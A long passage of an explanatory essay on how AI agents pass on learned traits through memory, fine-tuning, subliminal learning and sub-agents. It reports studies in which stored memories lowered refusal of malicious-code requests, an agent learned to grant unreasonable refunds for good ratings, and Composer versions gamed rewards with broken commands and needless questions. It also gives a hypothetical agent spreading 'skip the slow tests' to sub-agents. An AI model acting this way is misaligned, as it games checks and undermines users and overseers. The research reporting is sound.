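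A larger version of the experiment gave a smaller effect. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% on average without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The score without memory may be slightly inflated, because the team picked puzzles that the model could solve without memory, but this does not explain the decline from the first round to the tenth. Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped unrelated puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

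Other models showed a similar pattern when they managed their own memory over 400 steps. All four that Zhang and colleagues tested improved at first and then got worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% without memory to a peak of 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above its score without memory.

Rewriting can also be useful. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a text memory recalled 76% of what the test asked for when it rewrote its notes cleanly, but only 14% when it never rewrote them. With 40% of details corrupted, it still recalled 60%. The test covered only three histories, but it suggests an agent can make poor use of a long, unedited record. Both results could be right if some condensing makes a history usable while each further round adds errors.

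One remedy is to keep the original records alongside the summaries. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that systems can then recover details that a summary left out. It predicts that in systems that discard the originals, errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries, because a mistake in one affects what goes into the next. Standard tests of agent memory do not measure this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents that could choose what to do with their records mostly kept them whole and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise.

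The fidelity of inheritance through text memory therefore varies widely. An agent that starts from a copied file inherits it exactly, but one at the end of a long chain of summaries may resemble its predecessors only loosely. A useful method may be lost along such a chain before many agents have inherited it.

### How closely agents follow stored experience

A perfectly copied note has no effect if later agents ignore it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how stored examples affect later output in EHRAgent and two other agents, one that plans a self-driving car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too, a tendency the researchers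 call experience-following.

This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because similar questions tend to have similar answers anyway. In a more direct test, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same examples as before, but replaced its own earlier outputs with correct ones. It immediately did better. The gap grew over time if the agent normally stored everything, or everything that another model approved. Mistakes in memory were leading to new mistakes, which then entered the memory too.

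The effect on performance depended on what the agents stored:

| New records that the agent stores | Medical records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

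Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though only slightly for the network agent. The strict check did best in all three cases, but it needs the correct answers, which few working agents have. Xiong and colleagues used it as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. They also tried deleting records that had led to poor results. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with a language model as the judge.

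Deleting a bad memory may not remove its effects. Suppose a household robot stores the mistaken rule that cups are always in the fridge. It follows the rule, and its records fill with searches of the fridge. If someone deletes the rule, a model that later draws lessons from those records may infer it again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, and distinguish it from the simpler case in which an agent keeps retrieving the original rule.

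Their experiments support part of this account. In all four comparisons, agents did better when they discarded the guidance they had written after each task than when they stored it. With the model Llama-4-Scout, the success rate on simulated household tasks was 54.7% when the agent discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, the rates were closer, at 96.0% and 92.7%. These results show that storing guidance hurt performance, but they don't show that errors came back after deletion.

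Wang and colleagues traced each new rule to the records it came from, and then to its "parents", the stored rules that were in the agent's context when it produced those records. They flagged a rule as suspect if tasks that retrieved it succeeded less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, rules with a suspect parent were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This pattern resembles heredity, but it could also arise if parent and offspring were both retrieved for difficult tasks. Wang and colleagues do not claim a causal effect.

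Stored text can also help a model other than the one that wrote it. In another of their tests, GPT-5.5 wrote two versions of a set of skills for Qwen3-Coder-Next, one correct and one wrong. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 tasks without any skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones. A skill can therefore pass between models with entirely separate weights, unlike a coral's mutations, which cannot pass to an oak.

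### Memories that make agents less safe

A memory can make an agent better at its work and also change it in ways nobody wanted. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution. They had a programming agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and condense what it had learned into strategies. They then asked it to write malicious code. The strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests for which it produced harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references, and to decide for itself, brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9%.

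A longer context alone might have caused this by distracting the model from its safety training. Zhao and colleagues tested that explanation on other agents, built on seven models. They gave the agents a memory of only harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. All seven became less safe on all three benchmarks. For five of the models, they also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On a test of harmful web browser tasks, GPT-4o complied with 37% of requests at first, 51% with its memories and 38% with the extra instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The content of the memories therefore seems to matter more than their length.

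Zhao and colleagues explain that memories of successful work describe how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents even less safe. Memories of refusing harmful requests helped, but also made the agents refuse some harmless ones. Part of the effect is less worrying than it sounds, because in some cases (up to 39% for one model on one test) the memories had mainly corrected formatting errors that had previously stopped the agent from completing a harmful task.

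An agent can also learn from memory to please users at someone else's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which a questionable action, such as a service agent giving refunds, had earned good ratings, and placed them in the contexts of seven models. The models acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases on average with these memories, and in none without them. The histories did not come from the models' own interactions, so the test resembles copying a memory into a new agent. But the researchers designed the histories to make bad actions look successful, so the result shows how strongly such memories can influence a model, not how often they arise.

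A simulation from the same study comes closer to answering that. A service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they abruptly became less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. In this case, a single event changed the agent's later behaviour, much as a mutation in one cell can affect all the cells descended from it.

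*MemEvoBench* (2026), a test built around memories that are already faulty, gives a similar result. Removing the memory substantially reduced the rate of unsafe answers, including with a more elaborate memory system. This suggests that the changes in behavior are reversible as long as someone knows which memories to remove, since the weights are still the same.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that existing studies do not establish how often agents drift when nobody is attacking them. A proper test would need harmless experiences, a fixed set of safety questions and a record of which experiences the system kept or rejected. Zhao and colleagues' experiments meet the first two requirements, but they tested a few research designs, not the assistants people use every day.

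### Persona texts that users carry between chats

In all these systems, software carries the memory, but people may sometimes carry it too. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a wave of chatbot characters that it calls Spiral Personas, after one of their recurring themes. Some users and their chatbots posted "seeds" online, short prompts designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chats. Lopez traced nearly all the characters to ChatGPT, and probably to its model GPT-4o, but she reports that users fairly often carried them to other models and that the chatbot itself often seemed to suggest this. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes users who pasted one chatbot's text into replies to another account so that two chatbots could exchange messages.

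If a seed makes a new chat resemble an old one, and the new chat produces further seeds, the text is a form of inheritance. This can happen without a developer building a memory. It would be the third case, with a person doing the copying.

The evidence for this is weak, since it consists largely of online posts that one writer collected and interpreted. The characters' resemblance does not show that they descend from one another, because a single model could produce similar characters in unrelated chats. Biologists identify contagious cancers by their shared mutations. A similar test here would look for accidental features, such as an odd phrase or a misspelling, that pass from a seed into the texts the next chat produces.

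People also disagree about why users copy the text. A reader commenting on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users who believe the characters are conscious may spread them out of misguided altruism, in which case "parasitism" would be the wrong word. This motive would change how one judges the users, but the text they copy could still be inherited.

A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. One objection raised in discussion of the essay applies to any evolutionary account. It holds that training created these characters and that copying a model's weights introduces no errors for selection to act on. This is a good reason to doubt that the models are evolving this way, but users and chatbots can alter a seed each time they pass it on. The essay also proposes a test for selection on the texts. Strong selection should make them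 change and diversify, so if they still had the same style and attracted the same kind of user in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

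## Fine-tuning during use and the route back into model weights

Developers can change the weights of a model already in use by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Unlike a stored note, which influences an agent only when it is in the context, a change to the weights affects everything the model does from then on, even in sessions whose context contains no trace of its cause.

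### Full updates, adapters and training at test time

At each training step, software calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A full update can change every weight. This takes a lot of computing power for a model with billions of weights, and it produces a new checkpoint as large as the old one.

A cheaper method is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. A common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give its formula as

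*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*W*₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights, which stays frozen. Training changes only *B* and *A*, two much smaller tables that together form the adapter and whose product has the same shape as *W*₀. The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and *α* is a setting that controls the size of the change. A *W*₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, while its rank-8 adapter contains 65,536, or 1/256 of that. A developer can save the adapter as a separate file, attach it to any copy of the same model, or remove it to get the original model back.

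Test-time training adjusts a model's weights while it processes an input. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) presents a model that learns to predict each next word of its context as it reads, compressing the text into its weights. With a context of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it ran 2.7 times faster than a standard model, which refers back to the whole text at every step. Test-time changes are usually temporary, so the next input starts from the original weights.

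### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model helps determine how its own weights will change. The paper compares the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam because the rewritten notes are easier to learn from.

SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a short passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, which Zweiger and colleagues call a self-edit. Software then uses an adapter to fine-tune the model on the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

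The outer loop trains the model to write more useful self-edits. In each of two rounds, the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The team tested every self-edit by updating a copy of the model with it, and repeated this three times to even out chance, which made 750 updates per round. They kept the best self-edit for each passage and fine-tuned the model on those 50, so that it would write more like them. Finally, they tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions:

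| What the model trained on before the test | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, all 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own statements, without the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone made almost no difference, so the rewriting matters. Training on SEAL's rewrites led to only about seven more correct answers than training on statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, when the model learned one passage at a time, but about 43 more when it learned all 200 together.

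In a second experiment, a smaller model chose settings for its own test-time training on puzzles from ARC-AGI. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. But the test used only eight puzzles, and the team had picked ones that the model could solve with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a sequence of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated but did not collapse. This is a mild form of catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a neural network stores what it learns across the same weights, so new learning can overwrite old. Unlike a mutation in a coral's DNA, which normally leaves the other genes unchanged,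 an update that helps an AI model with one task can damage what it inherited from earlier updates.

SEAL had no mechanism to prevent forgetting, and it would be hard to run in a working product. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to test, and the test requires questions with known answers, which a working agent seldom has. The model chooses only its training data and settings, both in SEAL and in the follow-up system described in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026). That paper points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around the model.

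### What deployed systems do

SEAL and the model that trains on what it reads are research prototypes. In January 2026, *Transformer* reported that developers adjust a model's weights in big chunks before release, and that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change them. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still treated weight updates from deployment as a future step, and complained that AI companies were throwing away their most valuable data. He also described the opposing view, that such updates may never be necessary. If a context could hold six months of work, an agent might learn a job without changing its weights, and stored text would remain the main form of inheritance.

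At least one product already retrains its model on users' work. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint of its model, Composer. Software turns these interactions into reward scores, uses the scores to adjust all the model's weights, and checks the updated version before release. The cycle produces a new checkpoint every five hours.

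daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account gives modest gains for Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own measurements. AI Engineer (2026), in notes on a talk about later versions of Composer, identifies agents' interactions with users as the central source of feedback, but cautions that this does not mean Cursor trains on every interaction.

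A running instance of Composer does not learn in this scheme. Its weights never change, though what happens to it on Monday morning can affect the checkpoint that instances start from that afternoon. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* distinguishes online learning, in which a model changes slightly with each observation, from continuous training, in which a separate run produces a new version that must pass tests before it replaces the old one. Cursor's method is a fast version of continuous training.

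Datawizz (2026) sells other developers a similar service, which turns the records of a company's specialised model into training data for that model's next version. Nief and colleagues note that AI companies also let customers fine-tune models, often with LoRA. When customers do this, a person usually chooses the data and starts the training.

### Discarded, kept, copied or merged

When an instance's own weights do change, the update can meet much the same fates as a stored memory:

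| What happens to the update | What inherits it | Closest biological case | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system discards it after the task | Nothing | A mutation in a liver cell | A developer can choose to save it instead |
| One instance keeps it | That instance's later sessions | A long-lived body that accumulates mutations | The whole instance runs on the changed weights, so changed and unchanged cells do not compete |
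| Someone copies it with the instance | Every copy | A cutting or a coral fragment | Each copy is exact, and an adapter can move to another instance without the rest of the agent |
| A developer merges it into a shared checkpoint | Every instance of the new checkpoint | A mutation in a coral's stem cells that reaches its eggs | Merging averages changes from many instances |

A discarded update can still influence later models. SEAL's outer loop used hundreds of updated copies only to score the self-edits that had produced them. None of the copies' weights went into the next version of the model, but their scores determined what it was trained on. Selection shapes sterile workers in a similar way, through the success of their colony.

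Copying is also more flexible in AI systems than in plants, because a developer can copy just the adapter and attach it to another instance of the same base model, while a cutting carries the plant's whole genome. In *PNAS* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compared this kind of borrowing to how bacteria acquire resistance genes from other lineages, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

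Merging differs most from biological inheritance. Suppose a developer starts 100 instances from one checkpoint, fine-tunes each on different work, and averages the results. If Δ*W*ᵢ is the change in instance *i*, the new weights are

*W*new = *W*₀ + (Δ*W*₁ + Δ*W*₂ + … + Δ*W*₁₀₀) / 100

A change that only one instance acquired enters the new checkpoint at a hundredth of its original strength, and all later instances inherit it at that strength. By contrast, if one in a hundred of a coral's stem cells carries a new mutation, about one egg in 200 inherits it in full and the rest do not inherit it. Selection can then favour or remove the young that carry the mutation. The instances of a merged checkpoint all start with the same weights, so there are no inherited differences among them for selection to act on.

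The Scottish engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this problem against Darwin in 1867. If offspring blend the traits of their parents, a rare useful variation fades within a few generations. Genes are not diluted this way because they are passed on whole, but changes to a model's weights are diluted when the weights are averaged. A change that most of the 100 instances acquired would survive because their contributions add up, so merging favours what many instances have learned in common. A developer can also make some updates count more than others, and the effect on the model's behaviour need not shrink in proportion to the change in its weights.

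Darwin's own theory of pangenesis, with its gemmules from every part of the body, fits merging better than any real animal does.

### How an instance's outputs reach a later model

Cursor's method shows that an instance can affect later weights even if its own never change, because its outputs and people's reactions to them become training data. Datawizz describes, for example, an agent that suggests replies for a customer support team. When an employee edits a suggestion, the system records the edited version as the better answer. When a customer reopens a case, the system counts the earlier reply as a failure. The next version of the model trains on both.

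Developers also train "student" models directly on text written by "teacher" models, so that the students learn to imitate them. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that this can happen without anyone planning it, because the web pages developers collect as training data contain more and more AI-generated text.

Besides what the teacher's text says, such as a method for fixing a certain bug, a student can pick up traits that do not seem to be in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter rejected every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the required format. According to Vo and colleagues, it rejected 23 to 38% of the answers. Cloud, Le and colleagues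 then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student started from the same base model but never saw the instruction about owls. When asked for their favourite animal, such students often named the teacher's.

In this version of the experiment, the teacher's weights were frozen and its preference for owls existed only in its context, which is also where an agent keeps what it picks up during a task. Training the student on the teacher's outputs still put the preference into the student's weights. A frozen instance can therefore pass on what it has picked up in context if a later model trains on its outputs.

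Nief and colleagues report that Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B found it only for some animals, such as cats and pandas. Cloud's team also transmitted traits, including misalignment (a tendency to act against what people want), through computer code and written reasoning.

### Why the student needs the same base model

In the original experiments with numbers, the trait passed only between models that shared a base or behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this, which a simplified version makes clear. Let student and teacher start from the same weights, and let a small training step change the teacher's weights by Δ. For any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each part of the output responds to each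 weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the two movements together gives

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. This holds for any input, even a list of numbers unrelated to owls. The guarantee doesn't apply to a student with a different base model, because its outputs depend on its weights differently.

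The argument applies only to very small training steps and to a teacher whose weights have changed. It does not explain why a teacher that was only instructed to love owls also passes on that preference, or how strong the effect will be.

Later work has found some exceptions to the need for a shared base. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models. It also discusses a related effect in which the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers. This effect transfers between models more readily, apparently because the answers retain faint traces of the preference, which people and other models can often find if they look.

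A shared base is common when a developer fine-tunes one version of a model from the last, but less common when a developer trains a new model from scratch. This hidden kind of inheritance should therefore be much weaker in models trained from scratch, although they can still learn from the explicit content of the old model's text.

### How robust subliminal learning is

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest with adapters of medium rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the context. A student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of answers with the standard opening instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them.

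Feng and colleagues confirmed part of this and corrected the rest. Nief and colleagues had trained adapters of every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but small adapters need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the rate for each rank, the trait transferred most strongly with the smallest adapters. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. When the training set had 500,000 sequences, the preference also transferred strongly with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise found that transfer does not require LoRA, using teachers whose internal activity the researchers had altered directly.

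Feng and colleagues suggest that limits on how much a student can change push it towards simple solutions. A small adapter cannot memorise thousands of number sequences, but it can make the student a little more like a model that loves cats, which also makes the student more likely to produce those sequences. The team reported each type of student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so the 87% is not typical of ordinary training. The result is still a concern, because small adapters and large datasets are both standard choices.

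These experiments do not show whether hidden traits pass between Cursor's checkpoints. Cursor trains on rewards derived from users' reactions, whereas most of the experiments trained student models to imitate text. The experiments also mostly tested simple preferences for an animal, a country or a religion.

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait would last beyond one generation. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on text that expressed a preference for owls and had it produce number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those sequences, and repeated this through the tenth generation. Only numbers passed from each model to the next. Across three such lineages, the first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers to questions about animals, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. On average, each generation after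 the first mentioned owls about 90% as often as the one before it.

A filter meant only to check the format of a teacher's answers can determine whether a lineage passes on a trait. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because unusually many of the teacher's answers passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random starting conditions, the share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, whose teacher mostly answered in words, so few answers passed that the trait died out.

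### Lamarckian inheritance and the developer's filters

When someone copies an adapter that an agent acquired in use into new agents, those agents inherit an acquired trait, much as people once wrongly believed that a blacksmith's children inherited the strong arms he gained at work. A somatic mutation arises whether or not it would help the organism, and selection acts on it only afterwards. Fine-tuning changes the weights in a direction that improves some measured result, so its changes are useful much more often, at least by that measure. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore include Lamarckian inheritance among the reasons AI could evolve faster than living things.

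Some of these routes are more Lamarckian than others. Instances of Composer behave differently, users like some of the results more than others, and training makes the better-liked behaviour more common, but no single instance gets better at programming. This resembles selection among behaviours, although the next checkpoint does inherit the results of what instances of earlier checkpoints tried. Subliminal learning also passes on an acquired trait, but the trait need not be useful. For example, a model can acquire a love of owls from training on number sequences, though that love doesn't help it continue them.

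Write-back means adding a change acquired during use to the version that later agents start from. Developers can filter changes before write-back in ways that a coral can't. Competition among a coral's stem cells selects only for cells that survive and divide well, whereas a developer can test a new checkpoint on any task before releasing it. Datawizz says its service checks the quality of training data, removes sensitive information and releases new versions in stages. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also want developers to record where adapters and merged models came from and to review them before use.

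Such filters can fail if they measure the wrong thing. According to daily.dev, versions of Composer learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both habits improved the model's score without helping the user, much as a fast-growing cell line can spread through a body without helping the body.

Filters that inspect the content of training data can also miss subliminal traits. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026) used teacher models with a favourite animal to paraphrase ordinary text, and kept only faithful paraphrases. Student models trained on these paraphrases became about 19 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the text was unrelated to the animal, and about 18 points more likely when it contradicted the preference. The paper suggests that developers should track where training data came from and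 test the model that wrote it for unwanted traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that a method called STIFLE detects and blocks subliminal traits without harming the student's performance, but the traits in its new test datasets were also animal preferences.

Tests of the student's behaviour can also miss a trait if they are run only without the standard opening instructions. In such tests, Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the first teacher's did. When the team added that difference to the activity of an untrained model, that model began to mention owls, even without the instructions.

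## Whether launching a sub-agent counts as reproduction

When an agent launches a sub-agent, a new instance starts to run. This looks much more like having offspring than sharing a memory file or an adapter does, because those can carry what one agent learned to another but don't create the other agent. Whether this matters for evolution depends on what the new instance inherits from the agent that launched it, whether that inheritance can vary, and who decides whether there will be further copies.

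### Four acts that share a name

"Reproduction" can refer to at least four acts in AI systems. The most common is starting a sub-agent with a written task. A programming agent might start three sub-agents and tell one to search the code for a bug, another to read the documentation and the third to write a test. They all run on the same checkpoint as their parent and every other instance, so the weights contain nothing that the parent picked up during its work. A sub-agent gets only its written instructions, and any files they point to, from its particular parent.

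A developer can also copy a whole agent, including its memory and the context of a half-finished task, so the copy begins with everything the original had taken in.

An agent can also produce a new agent with altered code. This code is the software around the model, and it determines the new agent's tools, the steps it follows and what enters its context. The model can stay the same.

Finally, a developer can train a successor model. The successor may start from the old model's weights, learn from its outputs, or share only its design and some training data.

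| Act | What the new agent inherits | What varies | Who allows the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a sub-agent with a written task | The checkpoint and its instructions | The instructions | The agent, within limits set by the software around it |
| Copying an agent with its memory and state | The checkpoint, the memory and the current context | Nothing at first | Whoever controls the files, usually a developer or user |
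| Producing an agent with altered code | The parent's code with a change, usually with the same model | The code | Whoever runs the program that chooses parents |
| Training a successor model | Some mixture of weights, outputs, design and data | Potentially everything | The developer, who pays for the training and decides on release |

### Offspring, growth and transformation

Biologists have a similar problem deciding what counts as reproduction in plants and viruses. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts from a common-sense definition. Reproduction produces a new individual that is caused mainly by particular existing individuals, its parents, and is of the same kind as they are. This excludes growth, the appearance of something without definite parents, and the making of waste and artefacts. One could argue that launching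 a sub-agent falls under any of these instead.

The case for counting a new sub-agent as growth resembles an old argument about aspens. Hundreds or thousands of aspen trees may be stems, called suckers, sent up by a single root system. Some biologists count the whole clone as one individual, so they regard a new sucker as growth. The ecologist Daniel Janzen extended this view to dandelions that produce seeds without sex. He described all the plants descended from one fertilised egg as, in effect, a very large tree without a trunk. By the same reasoning, all instances of a checkpoint would be parts of one scattered individual, and starting another would only make it bigger.

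Godfrey-Smith argues that a new individual need not differ genetically from its parent. If it had to, a bacterium that divided without mutating would not have reproduced, yet bacteria clearly reproduce and evolve. Identical weights therefore don't prevent a sub-agent from being an offspring.

The parent agent contributes none of its own material to the sub-agent, which may seem a more serious problem. The philosopher James Griesemer holds that offspring must be made from parts of their parents. Godfrey-Smith replies with the example of retroviruses such as HIV. An infected cell builds the new virus particles from its own materials, and the old particle supplies only their form. Retroviruses still pass on small variations and evolve through this process, which he calls formal reproduction. Copying a file is similar, since no material from the original goes into the copy.

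The prion is the closest of Godfrey-Smith's examples to a sub-agent, and also the weakest case of reproduction. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes existing proteins of the same type misfold in the same way, changing only their shape. Godfrey-Smith thinks it very doubtful that this is reproduction, because it looks more like transformation. An agent that launches a sub-agent likewise takes a ready-made model and determines one feature of the new instance, the text it starts from. Unlike a prion, though, the agent also causes the new instance to exist, since it would not be running if the agent had not launched it.

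### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

Godfrey-Smith sorts reproducers into three kinds. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, uses its own machinery to make another of its kind. A collective reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce, such as the cells of a human body or the buffalo in a herd. A scaffolded reproducer depends on machinery outside itself, as a virus depends on the cell it infects.

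All four AI acts are scaffolded, because a data centre supplies the computers and other software loads the weights and starts the instance. Viruses also rely on outside machinery to reproduce, and they still evolve, so this dependence does not rule out evolution. But whoever controls the machinery can stop the copying. An agent and its sub-agents could together form a collective reproducer if the team produced new teams, but ordinarily the team disbands when the task is finished.

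Godfrey-Smith also compares collective reproducers on three scales:

- B, for bottleneck, is high if each new individual starts from a narrow stage such as one cell.
- G, for reproductive specialisation, is high if only some parts can found the next generation, as with a germ line.
- I, for integration, is high if the parts divide up the work, depend on one another and act as a whole.

Humans are high on all three scales, while a buffalo herd that splits in two is low on all three, since each half starts with many animals, most adults can breed, and a buffalo can survive outside the herd. A group can also be high on one scale and low on another. Godfrey-Smith's *Philosophy of Biology* describes sea anemones that form mat-like colonies with separate reproductive members and "warriors", but whose members interact only with their neighbours, so the colony as a whole is poorly integrated.

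Applying these scales to AI systems, or to a single cell, takes some stretching, because someone has to decide what counts as a part. A rough scoring looks like this:

| | B (bottleneck) | G (reproductive specialisation) | I (integration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen sucker | Middle: it grows from a group of root cells | Low: root tissue that also feeds the tree produces it | Middle: roots, stem and leaves need one another, but a sucker can survive separation |
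| Skin cell that divides | Low: each daughter gets about half the cell | Low: no part of the cell exists only to found new cells | High: its parts cannot live apart |
| Sub-agent with a written task | High: what the parent learned must fit into the instructions | Low if any agent can launch others, high if only a lead agent can | Middle: the agents share a task, but each could work alone |
| Copy with memory and state | Low: the copy receives everything | Low: any session can add to what the copy inherits | Middle: the memory needs a model, but not this particular one |
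| Agent with altered code | Middle: the code passes on whole, the parent's contexts do not | Low if the agent that does the work also edits the code | High: one faulty change can disable the agent |
| Successor model | High: all its instances start from one checkpoint | High: a separate training process makes it | Low: instances mostly work for different users |

A sub-agent's bottleneck differs from an egg's because an egg carries a full genome, including any new mutations, whereas a sub-agent's instructions leave out most of what the parent took in. Most of the parent's acquired changes therefore never reach the sub-agent. But a phrase included in the instructions is in the sub-agent's context from the start and can affect all of its work.

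Copying a whole agent is more like taking a cutting. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of Pinot meunier, a grape used in champagne. A mutation in the outermost layer of its growing tips makes the plant smaller and its fruit ripen earlier, and growers have passed on the mutation through cuttings for hundreds of years.

A skin cell divides using its own machinery, which makes it a better reproducer than any of the AI systems. Like the liver cell described earlier, it is still sterile, because its line ends with the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the biologist Richard Dawkins's distinction between a "germ-line" replicator, which can be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, and a "dead-end" replicator, which cannot. The DNA in a skin cell is a dead-end replicator, and so is an instruction that passes through ten generations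 of sub-agents and disappears when the task is finished.

### A phrase in a chain of sub-agents

Suppose an agent working on a large program comes to believe some tests are a waste of time. It adds "skip the slow tests" to the instructions it writes for its sub-agents. Those sub-agents start sub-agents of their own and may or may not repeat the phrase.

Let each agent start *k* sub-agents, and let an agent that has the phrase include it in each set of instructions with probability *c*. No agent invents the phrase again. Starting from one agent with the phrase, the expected number of agents that have it after *n* generations is

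(*kc*)ⁿ

Each cell below gives the expected number of carriers in the first, second and third generations, then the percentage chance that the phrase would eventually die out if the chain could go on forever.

| Sub-agents started by each agent | Copying probability 0.9 | Copying probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73; 100% | 0.3, 0.09, 0.03; 100% |
| 2 | 1.8, 3.2, 5.8; 1.2% | 0.6, 0.36, 0.22; 100% |
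| 3 | 2.7, 7.3, 19.7; 0.1% | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73; 100% |
| 4 | 3.6, 13.0, 46.7; 0.01% | 1.2, 1.4, 1.7; 60% |

The phrase is certain to die out if *kc* is below 1, just as an infection fades if each host infects fewer than one other on average. At a copying probability of 0.9, two sub-agents per agent are enough to give the phrase a chance of lasting, while at 0.3 it takes four. If each agent launches three sub-agents and the copying probability is 0.3, the phrase has a 63% chance of being gone by the third generation.

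These figures assume that an agent decides separately for each sub-agent whether to include the phrase. An agent that writes all the instructions at once may well include it in all of them or none. The expected numbers stay the same, but extinction becomes more likely. With four sub-agents and a copying probability of 0.3, the chance of extinction rises from 60% to 88%.

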